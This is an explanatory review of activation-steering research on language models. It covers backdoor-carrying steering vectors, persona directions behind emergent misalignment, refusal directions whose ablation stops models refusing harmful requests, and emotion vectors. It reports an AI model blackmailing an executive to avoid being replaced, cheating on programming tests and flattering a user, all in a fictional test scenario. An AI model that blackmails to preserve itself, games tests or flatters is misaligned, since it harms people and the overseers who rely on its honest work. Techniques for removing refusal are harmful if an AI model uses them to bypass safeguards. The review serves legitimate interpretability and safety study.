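A backdoor looks like something that a constant vector could not produce, because the model must behave differently with and without the trigger. Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained a vector that did it. They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the training kind. (Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report the backdoor.)

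Attention is the likely explanation. The current token produces a vector called a query, and each earlier token produces a vector called a key. The larger the dot product of the query with a key, the more information the current token takes in from that earlier token. If the steering vector adds a fixed vector s to the query, the dot product with an earlier token's key k grows by s·k. If s points along the trigger's key, this increase is large when the trigger is in the prompt, and otherwise there is no such key to match. The information from the trigger can then push the model towards the risky option.

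As a test, they restored the original model's queries at the last token while leaving the steering vector in place. When they did this at every layer from the steered one on, the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it illustrates that the same addition to the activations can affect behaviour differently on different prompts, because later layers can combine it with the prompt's content.

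### The hypothesis that training reuses existing concepts

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept behind the training examples, such as risk-seeking or London, and has circuits that use this representation for many purposes. Training finds a vector that activates the representation, and the existing circuits then produce the behaviour. This would explain how a model trained only to choose between options can also describe itself as a risk-taker.

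The way gradients add up favours a solution along one direction. When the same vector is added to the activations on every input, its gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual examples' activations. Components specific to individual examples tend to cancel in this average, leaving those the examples share. If all the examples involve risk, and one direction raises risk-seeking in all of them, training will push the vector along that direction.

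The hypothesis would be less plausible if a vector gave the model a concept it could not have encountered before, if random directions worked as well as the model's existing directions for the concept, or if the vector raised scores through a quirk of the test, such as a preferred answer letter. In the last case, the vector might not involve the concept at all.

The low similarity between training runs seems to count against the hypothesis that training finds an existing representation, but doesn't rule it out. Runs that find the same representation should end up with similar vectors, unless much of each vector has no effect. Suppose that u, p and q are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that later layers respond only to u. Then u + 3p and u + 3q work equally well, although their cosine similarity is only 1/10. If each run finds the useful component and adds a lot that does nothing in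 this way, nobody can identify the existing representation just by looking at a trained vector.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

A stronger test is to look for the concept in the model before fine-tuning. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws and the model began to give malicious replies to unrelated questions. Very small weight changes are enough to cause it. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix, and the direct effect of such an adapter must lie along one direction.

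Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on text similar to GPT-4o's pretraining data. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million directions that became most active after harmful fine-tuning, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

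Their explanation is a version of the reuse hypothesis. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Making a bad character more active is an easy way to make bad code or bad advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more probable. They point out that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. It only scores the model's answers and provides no harmful text to copy, which suggests that the training selects harmful behaviour the model had already learned.

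A single direction does not capture all of the trained misbehaviour. The toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Each training set led to a different mixture of misbehaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of any one direction.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They chose 126 autoencoder features because their descriptions suggested harm, deception, sarcasm or safety, and about 20% of these produced misalignment. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of replies misaligned, whereas fine-tuning reached at most 35%. As a control, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features that fine-tuning had shifted. On average, the random features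 made at most 0.2% of replies misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones, so the meaning of the features mattered. How far fine-tuning had shifted a feature did not predict its steering effect, so the largest change in a fine-tuned model may have little to do with its new behaviour.

They also fine-tuned models on the human-written web documents that activated these features most, such as stories about villains. This did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did, at rates of up to about 10%. One reading is that the model already has the bad character, and fine-tuning has to make it play that character when it acts as the assistant.

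In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which can be computed without an autoencoder, and made them for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each vector is the difference in mean activations between replies given under opposite instructions, after a judge model has discarded unsuitable replies. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the vectors could be used to predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tended to shift several traits together, so the traits were not cleanly separate.

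The reuse hypothesis requires these directions to exist before fine-tuning, and they do. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, made persona vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A partly trained model cannot follow instructions, so they had it continue descriptions of a character called Alex who intends to cause harm. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. But the directions kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The traits also appeared at different times. Evil was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

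This shows that a suitable direction is available, but not that fine-tuning uses it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that it does. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how misaligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, as adding a constant vector would.

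*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports that emergent misalignment is brittle. Differences in reply length between the datasets largely explained why a few harmless examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. The study also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. If the behaviour depends that much on superficial features of the data, an existing persona can be only part of the explanation.

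### Turning a fine-tuned model into a steering vector

A steering vector can also be found by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, instead of searching for a persona. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's to get a steering vector. They then added these vectors to the original model's activations at a few middle layers while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

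They tested the models on harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, and counted coherent harmful replies. The original model gave none. The fine-tuned model gave them to 19.8% of StrongREJECT requests and 28.7% of HEx-PHI requests, and the steered model to 23.3% and 35.3%. Steering also produced more such replies than fine-tuning in all five other models they tried. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. Among the harmful replies, the steered models' contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned models', so the vector carried over the general harmfulness better than the narrow task. However, the benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, and a vector that merely weakened refusal would also score well on them, so these results are weaker evidence of a malicious persona than unprompted malice would be.

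The effect rose and then fell with steering strength:

| Steering strength | Coherent harmful replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

At strength 5, only 4 of 313 replies passed the coherence threshold, so the model had become incoherent rather than safe again. The main comparison gives 23.3% for strength 3 instead of 12.8%, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact numbers.

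The result at strength 1 matters most for the reuse hypothesis. At that strength, the added vector equals the average shift that fine-tuning caused, but it had almost no effect, whereas the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to about 20% of the requests. The comparison isn't exact, because fine-tuning acts at every layer and on every token. Still, adding this constant shift in a few layers reproduced the behaviour only when the vector was two or three times as large.

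Cao and colleagues also projected the vectors onto k-dimensional subspaces to make low-rank versions. Harmful replies increased quickly up to about k = 4 and levelled off at k = 10. The harmful part of the change therefore occupies more than one dimension, but only a handful out of thousands. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also caused misalignment, but this alone does not show that they all point the same way.

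### Vectors that improve reasoning

Training one steering vector per layer can improve a model's maths reasoning, even though maths problems take many different steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, matching full fine-tuning. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 74.2% for LoRA and 76.5% for full fine-tuning. Only answers in a required format counted, so much of the base model's gain probably came from learning how to present an answer.

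They conclude that the base models could already reason, but this assumes that a vector can only amplify features a model already has. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, offer an argument that does not need this assumption. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which set the size of fixed changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%, whereas supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked answers raised it to only 83%. These are weight changes and not steering vectors, but 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store a method for solving maths problems.

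Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much information a model must absorb in each kind of training. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. A worked answer also contains wording and other details that don't matter for the task, and the model can't distinguish them from the parts that do. If so, behaviours learned from rewards should be easier to reproduce with one or a few vectors than behaviours learned from examples.

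Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks without training, 40.0% with a vector at layer 14 and 43.8% with full fine-tuning. Part of the gain may come from making the model less random, since the untrained model reached 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token instead of sampling.

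The vector at the last layer achieved about half of the full gain, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt improved the original model by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of what the vector gained. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step". This works only if the model can already solve the problems, so it fits a loose version of the reuse hypothesis, although the vector represents an opening word rather than a concept of reasoning.

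Vectors at other layers worked differently. When the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the improvement has no single direction throughout the network. Direction still matters within a layer. At layers 14 and 15, new vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the original ones performed worse.

If the vectors rely on features from pretraining, they should also work in other models derived from the same base model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues tested this with sets of vectors for all layers. In the table, 1 means the vectors taken from another model helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means they had no effect.

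| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

In all three families, vectors from the base model kept more than half of their benefit in the instruction-tuned model, while vectors moved from the instruction-tuned model to the base model kept much less. We would expect this if the base model's vectors use features that later training preserves, and the instruction-tuned model's vectors depend partly on features that the base model lacks. The maths models fit this pattern less neatly, because in the 7-billion-parameter family their vectors worked well in the base model but made the instruction-tuned model worse than it was without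 vectors.

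## Can one direction turn a behaviour both on and off?

One direction can turn some behaviours both on and off. In several chat models, adding a single direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it stops the model refusing harmful ones. Other directions are good at turning a behaviour on but poor at turning it off, or the reverse. The experiments in the previous section mostly added vectors, so they tested only half of the question.

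### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour on inputs that don't normally trigger it, and necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour on inputs that do. A direction can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Suppose a model refuses if a request is dangerous or if someone has told it to refuse, and it represents these two conditions along separate directions. Adding either direction causes a refusal, so each is sufficient. But if a dangerous request comes with an instruction to refuse, ablating one direction leaves the other to cause the refusal, so neither is necessary.

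Suppose a model asks for clarification only if a request is both ambiguous and important, and it represents each property with its own direction. Ablating either direction stops the model from asking. But adding the ambiguity direction doesn't make it ask about an unimportant request, because each direction is necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour.

Even a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of its activation's components along two perpendicular directions exceeds 1.5. Both components are 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. Adding 2 along either direction raises the sum for a harmless request to 2, so the model refuses. Ablating either direction lowers the sum for a harmful request to 1, so the model complies. An experimenter who found only one of these directions could easily mistake it for the whole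 mechanism.

### Subtraction is a different test from ablation

Experimenters often try to turn a behaviour off by subtracting the vector that turns it on. This can work very well even when the behaviour doesn't depend on that vector. Suppose the model in the last example also adds a third component to the sum, and that without steering this component is 0 for every request. Subtracting 1 along the third direction lowers the sum for a harmful request from 2 to 1, and the refusals stop. But the third direction plays no part in causing refusals, so ablating it changes nothing.

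Ablation has a different weakness, because zero may not be a normal value. If activations along a direction average 10 when the behaviour is present and 6 when it is absent, subtracting 4 moves the first average to the second. Ablation sets both to 0, which is further from 6 than 10 is. The behaviour may then disappear because the activation has become abnormal.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used addition, subtraction and ablation on the same behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts were 100 everyday requests with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. In 42 cases the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The steering vector was the mean difference between the activations just before these questions and just before the other replies, computed from half of the requests. Steering the model on the other half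 gave these results:

| Steering strength | Replies that asked for clarification |
|---|---|
| −12 | 0% |
| −6 | 4% |
| −3 | 16% |
| 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 12 | 86% |

The rate rose steadily with steering strength, and the replies stayed fluent even at the extremes. These interventions were large, since the strongest vectors were as long as a typical activation at that layer, about 12.

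Ablation had a smaller effect than strong subtraction. It reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other, while ablating a random direction barely changed the numbers. Most of the questions in both halves therefore depended on the direction, but some did not. Subtraction alone would not have shown this, because at full strength it eliminated all the questions. Probably other parts of the activation also made questions more likely, and strong enough subtraction outweighed their effect.

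Jalal-Kamali also checked whether the direction depended on the particular requests used to find it, by computing a vector from each half of them. The two vectors were close but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Some of the questions that remained after ablation may therefore be due to an imperfect estimate of the direction rather than a separate cause.

### Refusal and its cones

Refusal is the standard example of a behaviour that one direction can turn both on and off. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that adding a single direction induced refusal and that ablating the same direction suppressed it. Their result is the main reason people speak of "the refusal direction".

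Later work found that this direction is not unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) identified several independent refusal directions and multidimensional "concept cones", according to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026).

A cone contains every sum of non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither coordinate is negative. The subspace with the same basis is the entire plane, because a subspace also allows negative multiples. A cone describes the vectors to add to cause refusal better than a subspace does, because if adding v makes a model refuse, adding −v should make it comply.

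One direction can be enough to control refusal even if there are many such directions to choose from, as in the example in which the model added two components together. A cone of refusal directions is therefore compatible with the claim that one direction is enough.

### How many dimensions does refusal need?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how many directions it takes to control a behaviour, which they call its steering dimensionality. They begin with n contrast pairs, subtract the two activations in each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix H. They then extract k directions from H in three ways:

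- K-means clustering sorts the differences into k groups and uses the average of each group. With one group, this is the ordinary mean difference.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference from every row.

Subtracting the mean can make PCA miss the direction that the other methods find. Suppose three pairs have the differences (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Their mean is (4, 0), and the first direction from SVD is (1, 0), the direction of the mean. PCA first subtracts the mean, which leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), so its first direction is (0, 1). This direction captures how the pairs differ from each other and is perpendicular to their mean.

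The k directions become the rows of a matrix V. Additive steering with a subspace replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + Vᵀα

where α is now a list of k steering strengths, one per direction. Directional ablation becomes

h′ = (I − P)h, with P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and P projects h onto the subspace. The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that still works if some directions are redundant. With a single direction of length 1, both formulas reduce to the ones in the first section.

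The middle factor in P corrects for any directions that are not perpendicular. If h = (3, 2, 5) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the formula gives (0, 0, 5), because the directions span the first two coordinates. Ablating them one after the other gives (0, 2, 5) and then (−1, 1, 5), so the second step reintroduces a component along the first direction.

Wang and colleagues score each intervention by its success rate. (They call this score steerability, but it is not a slope against steering strength.) Addition succeeds if the reply shows the behaviour and is coherent, and ablation succeeds if the reply no longer shows the behaviour and is coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if the success rate S(k) satisfies two conditions, for addition and for ablation alike:

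S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t (monotonicity)

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t (saturation)

Each extra direction should help or at least do no harm up to t dimensions, and make little difference after that. The definition has no threshold for "little", so t is partly a matter of judgement.

Monotonicity is easier to satisfy for addition than for ablation. With addition, if a larger subspace contains the smaller one, an experimenter can set the extra steering strengths to zero and do as well as before. With ablation, every extra direction unavoidably removes more of the activation, which may include something the model needs to write coherent text. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models in the study, ablating three or five dimensions began to make the replies incoherent, and the success rate fell.

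Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal. The first is the refusal of harmful requests, which models learn in safety training. They derived its directions from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The second is refusal on instruction, in which the model follows a prompt to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. They derived its directions from the difference between refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. They used 200 contrast pairs for each kind and tried subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

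One dimension was enough to control safety-triggered refusal. Adding a single direction made the models refuse harmless requests almost as often as adding several directions did. Ablating a single direction suppressed their refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt also told the model to decline them. This agrees with the 2024 result.

More than one direction could work, as the research on cones would suggest. Clustering, SVD and PCA all found effective directions in Qwen, but only clustering and SVD did in Llama. PCA may have failed there because it discards the average difference, though the study doesn't test this.

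Five dimensions were not enough to control instructed refusal. In Llama, using more than three dimensions improved addition only slightly, and ablation remained ineffective in all four test conditions. These conditions combined harmful or harmless requests with different instructions. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The directions for safety-triggered refusal did little to suppress instructed refusal in either model.

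The five-dimension result is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of directions came from different tokens. The activations for safety-triggered refusal came from the end of the prompt, while those for instructed refusal came from the end of a finished reply. Hundia and colleagues found that the last token of a reply is often a poor source of steering vectors, so directions from a better token might control instructed refusal with fewer than five dimensions.

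This objection does not apply to the test in which safety-triggered directions failed to suppress instructed refusal. Those directions came from a suitable token and worked well on harmful requests, so their failure is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal depend on different parts of the activation, even though the replies look alike.

The safety-triggered direction may represent harmfulness more than refusal. The prompts used to find it differed in both respects, because the models refused the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A harmfulness direction would produce the observed pattern. Adding it would make the later layers process a harmless request as harmful, so the model would refuse. Ablating it would stop refusals that depend on harm, but a model instructed to refuse everything would still refuse. Wang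 and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and they tested only two fairly small models.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some of the clearest evidence that one vector can push a behaviour both ways comes from a much more capable model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

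The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation and not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, activation along the "afraid" vector rose with the size of the dose. (This does not imply that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues make no such claim.)

They then steered the model in a test of blackmail. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often the model used the affair as a threat:

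| Vector | Subtracted (strength −0.05) | No steering | Added (strength 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is one-twentieth as long as an average activation, so a small addition changed the rate a lot. The test used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

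The same two vectors changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks where it couldn't pass all the tests honestly. It could either admit this or find a trick that passed the tests without solving the problem. Across seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted at strength 0.1 and about 70% of the time with it added. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65% when it was subtracted to about 10% when it was added. In one task, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering, 100% of the time with "desperate" added at strength 0.05, and never with it subtracted.

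A low rate of blackmail did not always mean that the model was behaving well. When the experimenters subtracted "calm" at strength 0.1, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair, which does not count as blackmail because it gives up the threat. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, partly because the model exposed the affair to the company instead.

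Subtracting a vector can also turn on an opposite fault. Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The model encouraged the belief when "loving" was added. When "calm" was subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist. The unsteered model politely disagreed, which was better than either steered answer.

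These experiments show that the emotion vectors can control blackmail, but they don't identify a blackmail direction. Several vectors affected the blackmail rate, and not always in obvious ways. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, and subtracting "nervous" increased it. The blackmail experiments added and subtracted vectors but didn't ablate them, so they don't show how much the behaviour normally depends on any one vector. There is some indirect evidence that "desperate" matters without steering. Across six versions of the scenario, those that produced more blackmail also had higher activation along that vector.

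In a separate experiment, emotion vectors both tracked the model's preferences and changed them. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and its choices gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rate chess players. Activities with higher scores tended to have more activation along "blissful" and less along "hostile". Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the scores before steering strongly predicted how steering with that vector changed the scores (r = 0.85).

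### Why rare behaviours seem easier to turn on than off

In the blackmail test, the rate was 22% without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised it by 50 percentage points, to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to zero. The rate could not have fallen further, so the smaller drop is not evidence that the vector was better at turning the behaviour on than off.

We can compare the two effects fairly by converting the rates to log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a vector can shift them by the same amount in both directions. The table gives the effect of a shift of 2.

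| Rate without steering | After a shift of +2 | After a shift of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

For the first row, the odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. A shift of +2 multiplies them by e², or about 7.39, which gives odds of 0.151 and a rate of 13%. A shift of −2 divides them by the same number, which gives a rate of 0.3%. The vector is equally strong in both directions, but the rate rises by 11 points and falls by less than 2. In a test with 100 prompts, the rise would be easy to see but the fall almost impossible to detect. The same vector would look balanced for a behaviour that starts at 50%, and better at turning the behaviour off for one that starts at 98%.

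In the blackmail test, the rise from 22% to 72% is a shift of 2.2 in log-odds. An equal shift in the other direction would lower the rate from 22% to 3%. The measured rate was 0%, but distinguishing 0% from 3% requires many runs, so the result is consistent with an equally strong effect in both directions.

An experiment on a much more harmless behaviour allows a more exact comparison. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to list as many different animals as they could. Like people, the models tend to name several animals of one kind, such as farm animals, before they switch to another. The researchers took the steering vector from a classifier that used the activation just before each animal's name to predict whether the model was about to switch.

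In Gemma-2-9B, 29% of the animals came from a new category when there was no steering. Adding the vector at one of the middle layers raised this to 70%, and subtracting it lowered it to 7%. The two shifts are almost the same size in log-odds, at 1.74 and 1.69, although the rise was 41 percentage points and the fall was 22. Steering with random vectors of the same length served as a control.

However, suppressing the switches did some damage. In an example with few switches, the model kept naming the same farm animals, such as cows and goats, although the prompt had asked for different ones. Steering was also less balanced in some of the other models. Adding the vector had a more consistent effect than subtracting it across all five models, and subtraction was less effective in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Leckie and colleagues could not explain why some models were harder to steer.

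In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, by contrast, subtracting the direction had a larger effect than adding it. At a strength of 6, adding it raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 60%, a shift of 0.8 in log-odds, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 4%, a shift of 2.8. The 2.8 is uncertain because 4% was only 2 replies out of 50. Still, behaviours are not always harder to turn off than on.

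Log-odds can mislead too, because a rate is usually an average over many prompts. Suppose the probability of a behaviour is 1% on half of the prompts and 99% on the other half, so the average rate is 50%. Adding 2 to the log-odds on every prompt raises the average only to 53%, but would raise it to 88% if every prompt started at 50%. The same vector can therefore have very different effects on two datasets with the same average rate. Comparing each prompt with and without steering avoids this problem.

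Another way to avoid floor effects is to test addition and ablation on different prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for refusal. They added directions on requests the models would normally accept and ablated them on requests the models would normally refuse, so both interventions could change the refusal rate.

### When a behaviour really is harder to turn off

A behaviour can also be hard to turn off because something else keeps it going. Suppose that a behaviour has two independent causes. The first produces it 50% of the time and depends on the steering direction. The second produces it 40% of the time and does not. The behaviour is absent only if both causes fail, so its rate is

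1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%

Shifting the first cause by +2 in log-odds raises its probability to 88% and the overall rate to 93%. Shifting it by −2 lowers its probability to 12%, but the overall rate only falls to 47%. Even if the experimenter eliminates the first cause, the rate will not drop below 40%.

The two situations can be told apart by where the rate levels off. It falls close to zero, where it has no room to fall further, if there is a floor effect, but stays well above zero if there is a second cause, however strong the steering. Strong steering can disrupt the model in other ways, so a later drop means little if the replies have also become incoherent.

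Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found an asymmetry that a floor effect does not explain. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers. In one task, the answer can be the last or the first item in a sequence. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful in itself.

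They trained a model on both aligned and misaligned answers, then fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps to give only aligned ones. Next, they fine-tuned it for another 8 or 10 steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain (a set of items that tend to occur together). This made the model give misaligned answers in other domains and on some other tasks, much like emergent misalignment in larger models.

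To find a steering vector, they ran the aligned and misaligned models on the same inputs, subtracted one model's activations from the other's at a middle layer, and took the main direction of the differences. In two versions of the artificial language, they added this vector to the aligned model and subtracted it from the misaligned one. A steering strength of 1 equals the average difference between the models along this direction.

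| Language | Vector added to the aligned model | Vector subtracted from the misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Aligned answers fell from 96% to 23% (strength 5) | Aligned answers rose from 55% to 64% (strength 3) |
| Second | Aligned answers fell from 76% to 54% (strength 5) | Aligned answers rose from 38% to 44% (strength 5) |

The first row exaggerates the difference because the two strengths are not equal. Its rates are also averages over tasks that ranged from almost no misaligned answers to about 90%, and such extremes make an average harder to shift. The second row is a fairer comparison because the strengths are equal, none of the rates is close to 0% or 100%, and the misaligned model behaved similarly in every domain. Adding the vector still shifted the log-odds by 1.0, while subtracting it shifted them back by only 0.25. Individual prompts could be more extreme than these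 averages, but the two models would have to differ greatly in this respect to explain a gap this large.

Askin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moved the misaligned model into a state that a single direction can only partly undo. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changed the weights in the layers after the steered one. Those layers would then push the output towards misaligned answers whatever the steering vector did to their input. The aligned model does not have this problem, because its later layers still respond to the vector as they did before the last round of fine-tuning.

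The misalignment itself may not be very hard to reverse. Askin and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by training them on harmful advice and similar data. Fine-tuning these models on good answers to almost any one task in any one domain then reduced the misalignment to nearly zero, even when the harmful data had concerned something else. Fine-tuning can correct every layer that contributes to a behaviour, while a vector at one layer has to offset whatever the later layers add.

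Subtraction has also worked well on emergent misalignment in at least one large model, GPT-4o, where the "toxic persona" direction could turn the misalignment both on and off. The experimenters chose that direction for its effect on behaviour, whereas the GPT-2 direction was the largest difference between two sets of activations. Some of the apparent difficulty of turning a behaviour off may therefore come from using the wrong direction.

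## Does steering reproduce the model's own computation?

A steering vector can change a model's answer without putting the model into the state that normally leads to that answer. In the most direct test so far, the effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural change in activation, and the natural change by itself had almost no effect. Refusal vectors, however, work at their natural size. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases just by adding a vector and seeing the behaviour appear.

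### Changing a state and biasing an output

Suppose a model has reached 7 in a calculation and must now add 5, but it answers 13 instead of 12 after an experimenter edits its activations. The edit may have changed the stored 7 to an 8, to which the model then added 5, or it may just have made "13" a more likely answer. Changing the next step separates the two explanations. When the model has to add 6 instead, the same edit leads to 14 if it changes the stored number to 8, but still leads to 13 if it just makes that answer more likely.

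Steering can change a state, meaning a value that later layers use in their computation, or it can bias the output. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained to improve maths answers clearly biases the output, because there were no later layers to process it and it mostly made the model start with the word "To". Many vectors probably fall in between, changing how later layers process the prompt without writing a value that the model would have stored by itself.

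Successful steering doesn't by itself show that the model produced the behaviour through its usual computation. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, the later layers may be processing the request as harmful, or the vector may only be raising the probability of "I'm sorry", and the refusal looks the same in both cases.

### An edit that the model computes with

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which they knew exactly what should follow from a changed state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves between eight states and write the state after every move. Each state has a visible part with four possible values, which the model can work out from the moves while ignoring their order, and a hidden part with two possible values, which depends on the order.

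The moves follow the rules of either the quaternion group Q8 or the dihedral group D8. In Q8, we can write the eight states as ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, where the symbol is the visible part and the sign is the hidden part. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. Starting from 1, the move j followed by i leads to i·j = k, while i followed by j leads to j·i = −k.

Now suppose the model has reached k and written it down. The experimenters edit the activation at the token for the sign, so that it encodes −k, but leave the written text alone. The next move shows which state the model is using (i·k = −j):

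| Next move | Result from the written state, k | Result from the edited state, −k |
|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| −i | j | −j |

The model will give the results in the middle column if it ignores the edit, and those in the right column if it computes from the edited state. If the edit only pushes the model towards a plus sign, the model will write j after either move.

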